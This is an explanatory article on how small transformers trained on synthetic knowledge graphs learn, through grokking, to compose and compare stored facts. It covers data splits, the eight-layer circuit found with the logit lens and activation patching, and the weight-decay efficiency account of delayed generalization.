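# How grokked transformers compose and compare stored facts

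## Answering from facts held in the weights

Implicit reasoning is a language model's ability to combine stored facts and give the conclusion without writing out the intermediate steps. Much of the detailed evidence comes from very small transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that researchers train from scratch on invented facts. Such a model can learn to chain two facts or to compare two entities, usually long after it has memorized its training data, a delay called grokking. Comparison then works even for facts that appeared in training only on their own, but chaining fails when the second fact is one of these. Since 2024, a small number of papers have tried to explain and remove this difference.

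### Stored facts and supplied facts

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible continuation. These probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the link between tower and city must come from the weights. Researchers usually write such a link as a triple, for example (Space Needle, city, Seattle) or (Barack, wife, Michelle). Each triple is an atomic fact.

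The fact needed for an answer can also come from the prompt. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang et al., 2026) tests the same model on both cases. To answer "Which continent is Kenya located in?", the model has to draw on its weights. In a second task, the prompt contains lines such as "Kenya has marker dax", and the model has to return the marker. "Dax" means nothing outside that prompt, so the model can only get it from there. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue et al., 2024), which most of the later work builds on, calls the weights parametric memory and the supplied text non-parametric memory. It describes the two as complementary, because weights compress and integrate information but lose detail, while text in the prompt keeps all the detail and lets a reader check the source.

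A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when a question requires it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and found that recall, rather than absence from the weights, was the main limit on the strongest models' factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained their small model until it got more than 99% of its training facts right, so when it fails to combine two of them, the reason cannot be that it never learned them.

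Suppose a model has the facts (Barack, wife, Michelle) and (Michelle, born in, 1964) in its weights and must complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in ...". If it writes out its steps, which is called chain of thought, it first produces "Barack's wife is Michelle". It then reads the name as input on its next run and needs only one more lookup. If it reasons implicitly, it has to produce "1964" as the next word, so if it uses Michelle at all, it does so within one forward pass, that is, one run of the input through the network.

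The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists speed as one advantage of answering without written reasoning steps, since generating text takes time. Wang and colleagues give a more fundamental reason to study this ability, which is that written steps are not available during large-scale pretraining, when a model acquires its core abilities. A model that cannot combine facts internally during pretraining has to store each conclusion separately, in addition to the facts it follows from, so correcting a fact does not update the conclusions that depend on it.

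### Layers, positions and hidden states

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the small models, each entity and relation normally has its own token, so the query about Barack's wife is three tokens long: the head entity h (Barack), the relation r1 (wife) and the relation r2 (born in). The entity in the middle, Michelle, is the bridge b, and the answer, 1964, is the tail t.

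The model turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, one after another. After every layer there is again one vector at each position, the hidden state. The notation S[5, r1] stands for the hidden state after layer 5 at the token r1. Each layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small two-layer network) processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there:

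S[l, i] = S[l−1, i] + attention[l, i] + MLP[l, i]

Here l is the layer and i is the position. After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it predicts the token with the highest score. In an eight-layer model, S[8, r2] must therefore encode the answer to the query about Barack's wife.

These transformers are decoder-only, like the GPT models, so they use a causal mask, which limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. The states above "Barack" depend only on "Barack". Those above "wife" depend on "Barack" and "wife", which is enough to work out Michelle, but they contain no information that the question will ask for a birth year. Only the states above "born in" depend on the whole query.

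Each layer also has its own weights and runs exactly once. If only layer 2 stores a certain fact, layer 7 cannot look it up and can use only what layer 2 has already added to the hidden states. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes knowledge in ordinary transformers as tied to specific layers, in contrast with looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. This limit hardly matters for a question that needs one stored fact, but it matters a good deal when the model needs the result of one lookup to start the next.

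### Grokking

Researchers test a network on examples held out of training to see whether it has learned a rule or only the training examples. Accuracy on the two sets normally rises together, or held-out accuracy stalls and stays low. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that held-out accuracy can also rise long after training accuracy does. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic tables in which every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations it appeared in. For division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, the network got the training half almost entirely right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalization until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

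That run was chosen to make the delay striking. It was trained without weight decay, a standard setting that keeps pulling the weights toward zero. Elsewhere in the paper, weight decay was the most effective aid to generalization, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most other measures. On one task, with 25 to 30% of the table available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With large training sets, the two accuracy curves ran close together. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like those of Power and colleagues. Whether a network groks therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of data and training settings.

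Wang and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to observe grokking on stored facts. Their model took about fifty times as many training steps to generalize almost perfectly to new two-hop questions as it took to fit its training data.

### Circuits, and two ways to find them

Through most of this long wait, accuracy on the training data is already virtually perfect, so the training curve doesn't show what is changing. Researchers look inside the network for its circuits, the sets of internal states and connections through which it computes an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It leads from "Dallas" through an internal representation of Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas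 with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut running alongside the two-step route, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An eight-layer model processing a three-token query has only 24 hidden states, so the search can be far more thorough.

One tool for the search is the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from the middle of the network by the output matrix, as if it were the final state, to see which token scores highest. Applied to S[5, r1] in the query about Barack's wife, it should give "Michelle" if the model has already identified the bridge by then. This can work because every layer adds to the same vector, so intermediate states tend to resemble the final one. In some larger models, though, the lens produces nothing intelligible at lower layers. More importantly, the model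 may not use information that a researcher can read from a state. In a 36-layer model, Wei and colleagues could read the country named in a question from the hidden state well before the layers where interfering with that information affected later computation.

Patching, also called causal tracing, tests whether the model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on the query (Barack, wife, born in) and on a variant such as (Barack, mother, born in), then repeats the original run with one hidden state, say S[5, r1], replaced by its counterpart from the variant. If the answer changes from the wife's birth year to the mother's, that state carries the identity of the person in question to the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues did this over 300 queries and measured the strength of the connection as the fraction in which the result changed.

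Meng and colleagues had used an earlier version of the method to study where a language model stores its facts. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored single components to their original values. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, restoring a middle-layer MLP at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points on average, while restoring attention at the same token recovered 1.6.

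They then rewrote the weights of a single MLP to tie a subject to a new object, such as the Space Needle to Paris. On a test of 10,000 records, their method produced the desired answer 99.8% of the time, against 22.2% for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, reached 99.6%, so the editing score alone is weak evidence of where the fact is stored, and the tracing is better evidence. Most later studies have reached similar conclusions, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes them as strong empirical evidence that MLPs are a site of factual storage in large language models.

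### Two skills that ought to behave alike

Completing "Barack's wife was born in ..." requires composition, because the object of one fact is the subject of the next. Answering "Is Liam younger than Emma?" requires comparison. If the weights hold (Liam, age, 13) and (Emma, age, 15), the model has to retrieve both ages and put them in order. Each question requires two stored facts and a simple rule for combining them. Before Wang and colleagues studied these tasks, earlier work had found that models often fail to compose two facts they can state separately, that this failure is no less common in larger models, and that GPT-4 could not adequately compare attributes it could recall.

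Wang and colleagues tested composition and comparison in May 2024, in a paper presented at NeurIPS later that year as *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*. They trained models on atomic facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. For a small share of the facts, called out-of-distribution (OOD), they left out every conclusion. The other facts, which also appear in training conclusions, are in-distribution (ID). After grokking, the composition and comparison models both handled new combinations of ID facts. The comparison model also handled OOD facts, but the composition model's accuracy on them stayed at zero, with no sign of improvement after 2 million training steps.

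This is odd because the composition model completes the OOD facts correctly when prompted for them one at a time, and it reliably applies the composition rule to other facts. If a model held the rule in one place and the facts in another, it would show systematic generalization, the ability to apply a learned rule to any known fact. The comparison model behaves as if it does this, but the composition model does not. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers in which each model stores its facts, since a comparison can fetch both facts at the same time, while a composition has to fetch them in sequence.

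This failure is now called the "curse of two-hop reasoning", which *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with the same Barack and Michelle example. However, Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a standard transformer to compose OOD facts by presenting the atomic facts in an additional format during training, which suggests that the architecture alone doesn't cause the failure.

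Training a model from scratch on made-up triples lets the experimenter decide which facts appear, how often, and alongside which other facts. With an existing language model, the experimenter doesn't control the training data. If the model gives the right birth year for Barack's wife, it may have composed two facts, or its training data may have included a sentence that states the year outright. If it gives the wrong year, one of the facts may have been missing from the data. Wang and colleagues also point out that test questions keep ending up in training corpora. Fine-tuning an existing model on invented facts removes some of this uncertainty but introduces another kind. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that fine-tuned models could chain two facts when only one of them was invented, but not when both were. They suspect that facts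 from pretraining take a different internal form from facts learned later.

The model that Wang and colleagues used follows GPT-2's design, with 8 layers, 12 attention heads and hidden states of 768 numbers. Larger versions learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern. A version in which each entity had two tokens, like a first and a last name, also showed it, but took longer to generalize. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is some distance from practice, and that inducing and applying rules does not cover everything people mean by reasoning. They accept these limits because the setting gives them control over the data.

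## The synthetic facts and the test splits

### A random graph of 40,000 facts

Wang and colleagues generate the data for both skills with a random procedure. For composition, they build a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are entities and the arrows between them are relations. The usual version has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. For each entity, the procedure picks 20 different relations at random and points each one at another random entity. Each arrow is an atomic fact, so the graph holds 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts.

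The entities and relations are arbitrary symbols. A fact might read "entity 0, relation 0, entity 1", and the model has to memorize it because nothing about entity 0 indicates that the answer is entity 1. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the shape of a graph of such facts. Every entity has exactly 20 outgoing arrows, while the number of incoming arrows varies around 20. Occasionally two arrows from one entity lead to the same entity.

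The procedure then labels a random 5% of the facts OOD and the rest ID, which makes 2,000 OOD facts and 38,000 ID facts. All 40,000 go into the training data. The label only determines which facts the procedure may combine into inferred facts for training. It combines them by the rule of two-hop composition, which holds for all entities h, b and t and all relations r1 and r2:

(h, r1, b) ∧ (b, r2, t) ⟹ (h, r1, r2, t)

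If r1 leads from h to b and r2 leads from b to t, then r1 followed by r2 leads from h to t. The first two are atomic facts, the first hop and the second hop, and the third is the inferred fact. A training example for the inferred fact consists of h, r1, r2 and t, without the bridge b, and the model learns to predict t from the other three symbols. Because an entity never has the same relation twice, each query has exactly one right answer.

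### Four types of two-hop query

A graph of five people and four facts can show every type of query. Suppose that (Ada, boss, Ben) and (Ben, sister, Cora) are ID facts, and that (Eli, boss, Ben) and (Ben, teacher, Dev) are OOD facts. Ben is the bridge in every two-hop query. The query (Ada, boss, sister) asks for the sister of Ada's boss, and the answer is Cora. The two letters of a query's type give the status of its first and second hops, in order.

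| Type | Example query | First hop | Second hop | Answer | Possible queries in the full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | (Ada, boss, sister) | (Ada, boss, Ben), ID | (Ben, sister, Cora), ID | Cora | about 722,000 |
| OI | (Eli, boss, sister) | (Eli, boss, Ben), OOD | (Ben, sister, Cora), ID | Cora | about 38,000 |
| IO | (Ada, boss, teacher) | (Ada, boss, Ben), ID | (Ben, teacher, Dev), OOD | Dev | about 38,000 |
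| OO | (Eli, boss, teacher) | (Eli, boss, Ben), OOD | (Ben, teacher, Dev), OOD | Dev | about 2,000 |

The counts in the last column follow from the size of the graph. Any fact can be the first hop of 20 queries, because the entity it leads to has 20 facts of its own. The full graph therefore allows 40,000 × 20 = 800,000 queries. A fact is ID with probability 0.95 and OOD with probability 0.05, which gives:

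- II: 0.95 × 0.95 × 800,000 = 722,000
- OI: 0.05 × 0.95 × 800,000 = 38,000
- IO: 0.95 × 0.05 × 800,000 = 38,000
- OO: 0.05 × 0.05 × 800,000 = 2,000

Zhang and colleagues use 3,000 test queries each for II, OI and IO, but only 1,987 for OO, presumably because their graph contains no more. The expected number is 2,000, and the random split can shift it by a few dozen either way. *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, which uses a graph of the same size, also reports nearly 2,000 OO test queries. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, list 3,000 OO queries for such a graph, about a thousand more than it should contain, so their figure may be a target rather than a count.

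Only II queries appear in training, and only some of them. The ratio φ fixes how many:

φ = (number of inferred facts in training) / (number of ID atomic facts)

Wang and colleagues use φ = 7.2 in their main composition experiment, so training includes 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 inferred facts, about 38% of the possible II queries. There are about 19 II queries for every ID fact, so φ cannot go much above 19. Wang and colleagues also try φ = 18, which leaves about 5% of II queries out of training.

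Every training inference has one first hop and one second hop, so φ is also the average number of times an ID fact appears in each position. At φ = 7.2, an ID fact appears on average 7.2 times as a first hop and 7.2 times as a second hop. An OOD fact never appears in either position, whatever φ is. Raising φ makes a model generalize sooner.

The II queries left out of training show whether a model has learned the rule or only the answers it was trained on. The OO queries test systematic generalization. Wang and colleagues tested only these two types, but when a model fails on OO queries, either hop could be responsible, because both facts are OOD. Ye and colleagues therefore added OI and IO queries, which each contain one OOD fact, and Zhang and colleagues used them too. In both studies, models learned to answer OI queries late in training but did not learn to answer IO queries, which suggests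 that the second hop is responsible for the failures.

### What "out-of-distribution" means here

Out-of-distribution (OOD) facts here are facts that the model trains on but never sees used in a training inference. For example, the model trains on (Ben, teacher, Dev) and can complete it, but no inference in training uses that fact. This meaning is narrower than the usual one in machine learning, where OOD data usually differ in kind from the training data, as photographs do for a model trained on drawings. Because the facts are split individually, ID and OOD facts share the same entities and relations, and the model also sees Ben, Dev and "teacher" in other facts. An entity has on average 19 outgoing ID facts and one outgoing OOD fact. In the small graph, training can include the query (Ada, boss, sister), which passes through Ben. In a larger graph, it would also include queries that end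 with someone else's teacher.

An OOD fact is therefore different from an unseen fact. If the training data omitted (Ben, teacher, Dev), the model could not infer that Dev is Ben's teacher, because the procedure picked Dev at random from all the entities. Wang and colleagues withhold facts in a harder version of the comparison task, but there the model can work out the missing values from other comparisons.

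It also differs from an unseen entity. A model cannot learn facts about a symbol it never encounters, so experiments that split entities between the ID and OOD sets still train on facts about all of them. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) assigns 90% of the entities, rather than of the facts, to the ID set. It builds training inferences only from these, and every entity along an OOD test path comes from the other 10%. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs that share 50 relations but no entities. Each graph has 500 entities with 10 facts apiece. The model trains on all 10,000 atomic facts and on 10,000 two-hop queries from the first graph, or two per atomic fact in that graph (φ = 2). The OOD test uses queries from the second graph.

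Fu and colleagues say that their two-graph test follows the protocol of Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues split the facts of a single graph. The two-graph test is harder, as Fu and colleagues argue when they compare it with a 5% split. In the one-graph version, an entity on the path of an OO query has usually served as a bridge many times in training, whereas no entity in the second graph ever has. OOD accuracies from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

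*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) uses "OOD" more broadly still. Its training data normally contain no two-hop queries, so all such queries count as OOD, and the model has to compose facts without having seen an example. A model trained on the data of Wang and colleagues has seen hundreds of thousands of examples.

Another test uses chains longer than those in training. For example, a model trained only on two-hop queries might be asked for the boss of the sister of Ada's boss, using only ID facts. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* calls this depth extrapolation and distinguishes it from systematic generalization, where the chain is no longer than those in training but its facts have never been part of one. Ye and colleagues also built three-hop data, but they trained on three-hop queries, so their OOD queries differ from the training queries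 in their facts, not their length. Their graph has 1,000 entities and 10,000 facts, and they raised the OOD share to 20% to get enough test queries. Of about a million possible three-hop chains, only about 125 would consist entirely of OOD facts at a 5% share, compared with about 8,000 at 20%.

It is uncertain how closely OOD facts resemble anything in real training text. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* compares them to rarely mentioned knowledge that a model sees as plain text in pretraining but never as part of an answer to a reasoning question. Ye and colleagues argue that most entities in real text appear in richly connected contexts and only a minority in isolation, which would justify the 95:5 split, though they accept that the split may look biased. Both comparisons are plausible, but neither is based on a count from a training corpus.

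### The comparison data

The comparison data use 1,000 entities, 20 attributes such as age, and 20 ordered values, with no graph connecting the entities. Every entity gets a random value for every attribute, which makes 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 atomic facts of the form (Liam, age, 13). Wang and colleagues randomly label 90% of these facts (18,000) ID and 10% (2,000) OOD. They again label each fact separately, so Liam's age could be an ID fact and his height an OOD fact.

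Each attribute a has three labels of its own, written a<, a= and a>. For age, they are "younger", "contemporary" and "older". For all entities e1 and e2, attributes a and values v1 and v2, the rule is:

- (e1, a, v1) ∧ (e2, a, v2) ∧ v1 < v2 ⟹ (a, e1, e2, a<)
- (e1, a, v1) ∧ (e2, a, v2) ∧ v1 = v2 ⟹ (a, e1, e2, a=)
- (e1, a, v1) ∧ (e2, a, v2) ∧ v1 > v2 ⟹ (a, e1, e2, a>)

In this format, the earlier question about Liam and Emma becomes the query (age, Liam, Emma), and the answer is "younger". Swapping the names changes the answer to "older". The attribute comes after the entity in an atomic fact but first in a comparison. Each value is just a symbol to the model, so nothing in the input shows that 13 is less than 15. The model has to learn the order of the values from the comparisons in its training data.

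The ratio φ is defined the same way for comparison, but the same value covers a much smaller share of the possible queries. For each attribute, about 900 entities have an ID value, which gives roughly 900 × 900 ordered pairs, or about 16 million over all 20 attributes. At φ = 7.2, training includes 7.2 × 18,000 = 129,600 comparisons, less than 1% of the possible queries.

Wang and colleagues test comparison on unseen pairs in which both values are ID and on pairs in which both are OOD. Guessing works far better here than in composition, where a random guess among the entities is right about once in 2,000 tries. If the procedure draws all values with equal probability, two entities have the same age in about one case in twenty, so a model that always answered "younger" or always answered "older" would be right about 47.5% of the time.

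### The standard model and its training

Most of the experiments that follow use the eight-layer model of Wang and colleagues or a very similar one. Each entity, relation, attribute, value and label has one token. Wang and colleagues train the model with AdamW, a common algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's update and applies weight decay as a separate step. They set the weight decay to 0.1 and the learning rate, which scales the updates, to 10⁻⁴ after a warm-up of 2,000 steps.

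Each training step uses a batch of 512 examples. At φ = 7.2, the composition data contain 40,000 atomic and 273,600 inferred facts, so one pass through them takes about 610 steps. Wang and colleagues' model still failed on OO queries after 2 million steps, which is more than 3,000 passes.

Later studies change the batch size and training time. Ye and colleagues use batches of 1,024, and Zhang and colleagues use 1,024 on each of four processors, so step counts are not directly comparable across papers. Wang and colleagues trained their models for at most 96 hours. Ye and colleagues allowed up to three weeks to ensure that generalization to OI queries was stable, and the main run of Zhang and colleagues took 3.5 million steps and 263 hours.

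Venuto and Venuto use a weight decay of 0.03. Their main experiments use a smaller, denser graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, with φ = 12.6. Every entity has all 20 relations, which gives 4,000 atomic facts and, by the same arithmetic as before, only about 200 possible OO queries. They also ran their experiments on the original, full-scale data.

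## The circuit for two-hop composition

### One query through eight layers

After grokking, the eight-layer model answers the query (Barack, wife, born in) in two stages, split at about layer 5. The lower layers turn "Barack" and "wife" into Michelle, and the upper layers turn Michelle and "born in" into 1964. Wang and colleagues call the path from the three tokens to the answer the generalizing circuit.

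Layer 0 consists of the vectors that encode the three tokens and their positions. By layer 5, the model has looked up the first fact at the position of "wife", and S[5, r1] encodes Michelle. As Ye and colleagues point out, the causal mask makes the states at "wife" identical whether or not another relation follows. The model therefore computes the same S[5, r1] when it completes the atomic fact (Barack, wife, Michelle).

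The model does much less at the position of "born in" during these layers. It can't look up a birth year until it has identified the person, and that result only becomes available in the neighboring position at about layer 5. Until then, it carries the second relation forward unprocessed, so S[5, r2] still encodes "born in", even if another name replaces "Barack" or another relation replaces "wife".

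In layers 6 to 8, the position of "born in" receives Michelle from S[5, r1], the model retrieves the second fact, and S[8, r2] encodes 1964. Attention must transfer Michelle between positions. The MLPs probably retrieve the fact, since there is evidence that they store facts, but the experiments of Wang and colleagues do not separate the two steps.

This route requires (Michelle, born in, 1964) to be stored in the upper layers, but the model also needs it in the lower layers, where it looks up first hops. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers hold all the atomic facts and the upper layers hold a second copy of those used as second hops in training. They say this also explains the failure on OOD facts.

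### Three runs for each hidden state

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues used a model with 2,000 entities and φ = 9.0, which had 342,000 inferred facts in its training data. They drew 300 of these facts at random to use as queries. The model answers training queries correctly from the start of grokking to the end, so the researchers could test checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the whole period on the same queries. But the model had already memorized these 300 answers, so the conclusion that the same circuit handles new queries is an inference from the rise in test accuracy over the same period.

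They read the hidden states with the logit lens, first passing each state through the model's final normalization layer, which rescales it as the model does before making a prediction. Then they patched each state in turn to measure how much the answer depended on it. This takes three runs: a normal run, a run on a perturbed query, and a repeat of the normal run with one state overwritten by its value from the perturbed run. To perturb the query, they replaced only the token at the position they were testing with a random token of the same type, keeping only replacements that changed the model's answer. For example, to test S[5, r1], they might replace "wife" with "mother". The causal strength of a state is the share of the 300 queries in which overwriting it changes the top token at S[8, r2].

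Replacing a token keeps the input more realistic than the random noise used by Meng and colleagues, which can push a network into states it never reaches on normal text.

The intervention on S[5, r1] leaves the states above "born in" unchanged up to layer 5, so the new value can affect the answer only if layers 6 to 8 use it. A high strength therefore means that the upper layers depend on what the lower layers computed at the position of "wife".

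Patching shows that a state affects the answer, but not what the state represents. Any change of answer counts as an effect, including a change to a year that has nothing to do with Barack's mother. Ye and colleagues raise this objection to ordinary patching in general. Wang and colleagues use the logit lens to identify what the state represents, so their claim that S[5, r1] works as "Michelle" needs evidence from both methods.

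### From nine states to six

Wang and colleagues measured the causal strength of all 21 states in layers 1 to 7 on the prediction state S[8, r2]. For the circuit, they considered only the nine states in layers 0, 5 and 8, and removed three of them.

| State | What it encodes in the example | Status in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| S[0, h] | Barack | Kept |
| S[0, r1] | wife | Kept |
| S[0, r2] | born in | Kept |
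| S[5, h] | – | Removed: little effect on the answer after grokking |
| S[5, r1] | Michelle | Kept |
| S[5, r2] | born in | Kept |
| S[8, h] | – | Removed: no path to the prediction |
| S[8, r1] | – | Removed: no path to the prediction |
| S[8, r2] | 1964 | Kept: the prediction |

The two removals in layer 8 follow from the architecture. States in layer 8 depend on states in layer 7, so S[8, h] and S[8, r1] cannot influence each other or any other state in that layer. Removing S[5, h] is an empirical decision. It makes sense if the lower layers have already moved the information the model needs about Barack to the position of "wife".

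They also removed the links from "Barack" and "wife" in layer 0 to S[5, r2], because replacing either token did not affect that state after grokking. Five links remain. "Barack" and "wife" both lead to S[5, r1], "born in" leads to S[5, r2], and these two states lead to the answer.

The circuit diagram is simpler than the network. Wang and colleagues present the causal strengths as colours on a heat map and give no cut-off below which a link counts as weak, so the diagram may omit a link that matters for a small share of queries. The states are also snapshots taken after whole layers, so they show where information sits but not which attention heads or MLPs put it there. The diagram includes only layers 0, 5 and 8, which may make the boundary between the two hops look sharper than it is.

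The evidence that S[5, r2] is independent of the first two tokens has a similar weakness. For a target state in the middle of the network, the method checks only whether the top token changes, so S[5, r2] could keep "born in" as its top token and still contain some information about Barack. According to the checklist accompanying the conference version, Wang and colleagues also did not report error bars or run extensive repeats, though they say preliminary checks showed little effect of randomness.

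### What changes between the start and the end of grokking

Wang and colleagues date the start of grokking to when training accuracy levels off. From then until grokking ends, they found two large changes inside the circuit and one feature that hardly changes.

The causal link from S[5, r1] to the answer starts very weak and grows strong. Overwriting S[5, r1] early on usually leaves the answer at 1964, but after grokking it usually changes the answer.

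The second relation also becomes readable at S[5, r2]. Wang and colleagues measured this by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the right token's position in the logit lens ranking, averaged over queries. A token in fourth place, for example, scores 0.25. The score for second relations such as "born in" rises during grokking.

Throughout this period, however, the bridge is readable at S[5, r1], because the model trains on the atomic fact (Barack, wife, Michelle) and has to predict "Michelle" at this position. So the first lookup works from the start of grokking, but its result has almost no influence on the answer to the two-hop query.

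At the stage when the link is weak, the answer still depends on "wife", since the perturbed run with another relation gives a different answer. Information about "wife" can reach the last position only through attention to the position of "wife". If overwriting S[5, r1] makes no difference, then enough of this information must have reached the last position before layer 6. By the end of grokking, S[5, r2] no longer responds to "Barack" or "wife", and the information reaches the last position in the upper layers.

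The early crossing probably means that the model at first ties the whole combination of Barack, wife and born in directly to 1964, without passing through Michelle, which is also how Wang and colleagues interpret it. The lower layers could in principle be doing both lookups, but then the model would also answer new queries. In the run with φ = 7.2, accuracy on held-out II queries peaked at 9.2% before training accuracy levelled off. On this reading, the second hop, in which layers 6 to 8 use the bridge and the relation to retrieve the tail, forms late.

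The rise in readability at S[5, r2] fits this account but is weaker evidence for it. The answer depends on "born in" at every stage, so the network must have had that information all along. The logit lens detects whether the state resembles the output vector for "born in", so it could miss the same information in another form. Still, a late second lookup would need an unmixed copy of the relation, whereas a memorized answer would need a mixture of all three tokens.

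Wang and colleagues also ran a version with two-token entities (a first and a last name). In the setting where 40 entities on average shared each first name, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input, to predict the bridge's second token from S[5, r1]. The probe's accuracy improved during grokking and was perfect by the end.

Completing an atomic fact doesn't require the bridge's second token at the position of r1. The model only has to predict the first token there, and it can work out the second one position later. In a two-hop query, the first name alone would leave about 40 candidates for the second lookup, so the second token seems to appear at S[5, r1] because the upper layers need it. For entities with longer names, then, only the first token of the bridge is present from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that this extra storage may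 be one reason grokking takes longer in the two-token version.

### A second search for the boundary

Zhang and colleagues trained their own model on data of the same design, with φ = 7.2, and used the logit lens to track probabilities instead of ranks across the layers. In the final model, the bridge has a high probability at the position of r1 by layer 5. At the position of r2, r2 itself is probable up to layer 5. From layer 6, its probability falls and the tail's rises. A checkpoint from step 100,000, when the model had generalized to II queries but not yet to OI queries, shows the same pattern.

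The agreement with Wang and colleagues is not fully independent, since the architecture and data recipe are the same. It does show that the boundary is not a quirk of one training run, but it does not show where the boundary would fall in a network of a different depth.

Zhang and colleagues also directly tested the transfer of the bridge. They blocked attention from the r2 position to the r1 position in a window of three consecutive layers, and moved the window up through the network. Blocking attention in the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop accuracy, but accuracy fell to nearly zero when the window covered layers 6 to 8.

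This addresses much of what the top-token readings leave open. If S[5, r2] contained enough hidden information about Barack's wife to produce the answer, cutting the connection after layer 5 should have done little harm. The result for the lower layers is less conclusive because cutting a window of three layers still lets the other lower layers pass information across.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment on single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity in queries such as (Barack, wife). Accuracy dropped considerably when they blocked a window in the lower layers, but only slightly when the window was in layers 6 to 8. The first hop of a two-hop query is the same computation as recalling a single fact, so its lookup should also happen in the lower layers.

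Ye and colleagues use a stricter form of patching to test what a state encodes. They take a state from one query, insert it at the same place in an unrelated query, and count a success only if the model gives the answer that the transplanted entity implies. For instance, if they move S[5, r1] from (Barack, wife, born in) into (Liam, boss, employer), the model must name Michelle's employer. A random disturbance would hardly ever produce that answer, so a success means that the state works as "Michelle" in an unrelated query.

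After generalization, the successes were concentrated at the position of r1 in the middle layers, and Ye and colleagues chose layer 5 as their reference point. During memorization there were almost no successes, which matches the weak link that Wang and colleagues found at the start of grokking.

In models trained on three-hop queries, Ye and colleagues took S[5, r1] to represent the first bridge and S[6, r2] the second. In both places, states for the same bridge became more alike as accuracy rose. If the bridges are represented there, the second lookup can take as little as one layer.

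The studies disagree on one point, whether the bridge has formed during memorization. Wang and colleagues report that it is readable at S[5, r1] from the start of grokking. Ye and colleagues could decode it with the logit lens in 92.1% of cases during memorization when the first hop was an ID fact. But in Zhang and colleagues' checkpoint from step 3,000, the tail already has a substantial probability while the bridge has not clearly formed.

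Part of the difference may come from the measures. With a vocabulary of about 2,200 tokens, a bridge can rank first and still have a low probability, so a high success rate is compatible with a faint probability curve. Timing could also play a role, but it is unclear in which direction. Zhang and colleagues used batches eight times as large, so their model had seen the data about 39 times by step 3,000. Wang and colleagues' model levelled off in training accuracy at around step 14,000, after about 23 passes. Zhang and colleagues' checkpoint is therefore later in passes through the data but much earlier in weight updates.

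The disagreement is about how early the model completes the first hop. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the answers, arguing that a model must have memorized the tail if it gives the tail a high probability before it has a clear bridge.

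## Why the general circuit appears only after long training

### Learning after the training data is fitted

At φ = 7.2, Wang and colleagues' model had fitted its training facts by about step 14,000. By then, it had answered at most 9.2% of the held-out II queries correctly. Its accuracy on them came close to 100% only at about step 700,000, after more than 1,100 passes through the training data.

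An accuracy of 9.2% is still well above chance. Only about 200 of the 2,000 entities have any given relation, so a model that used only r2 and guessed among the entities r2 leads to would be right about 0.5% of the time. By step 14,000, the model had therefore learned a little that carries over to new queries.

The transformer already answers almost every training example correctly before the general circuit appears, so further training seems to have little left to correct. Any explanation of grokking has to account for why the model changes its method anyway.

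### The efficiency argument

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave a general answer. A network that gets every training example right can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, which means giving the right answer a higher score, or logit. Larger logits normally take larger weights, and weight decay penalizes large weights. The network therefore minimizes a sum of two terms:

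total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their overall size, called the parameter norm, and α is the strength of weight decay. Suppose two circuits both give the right answers, but one produces the same logits with a smaller norm. Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other, even though accuracy on the training data doesn't change.

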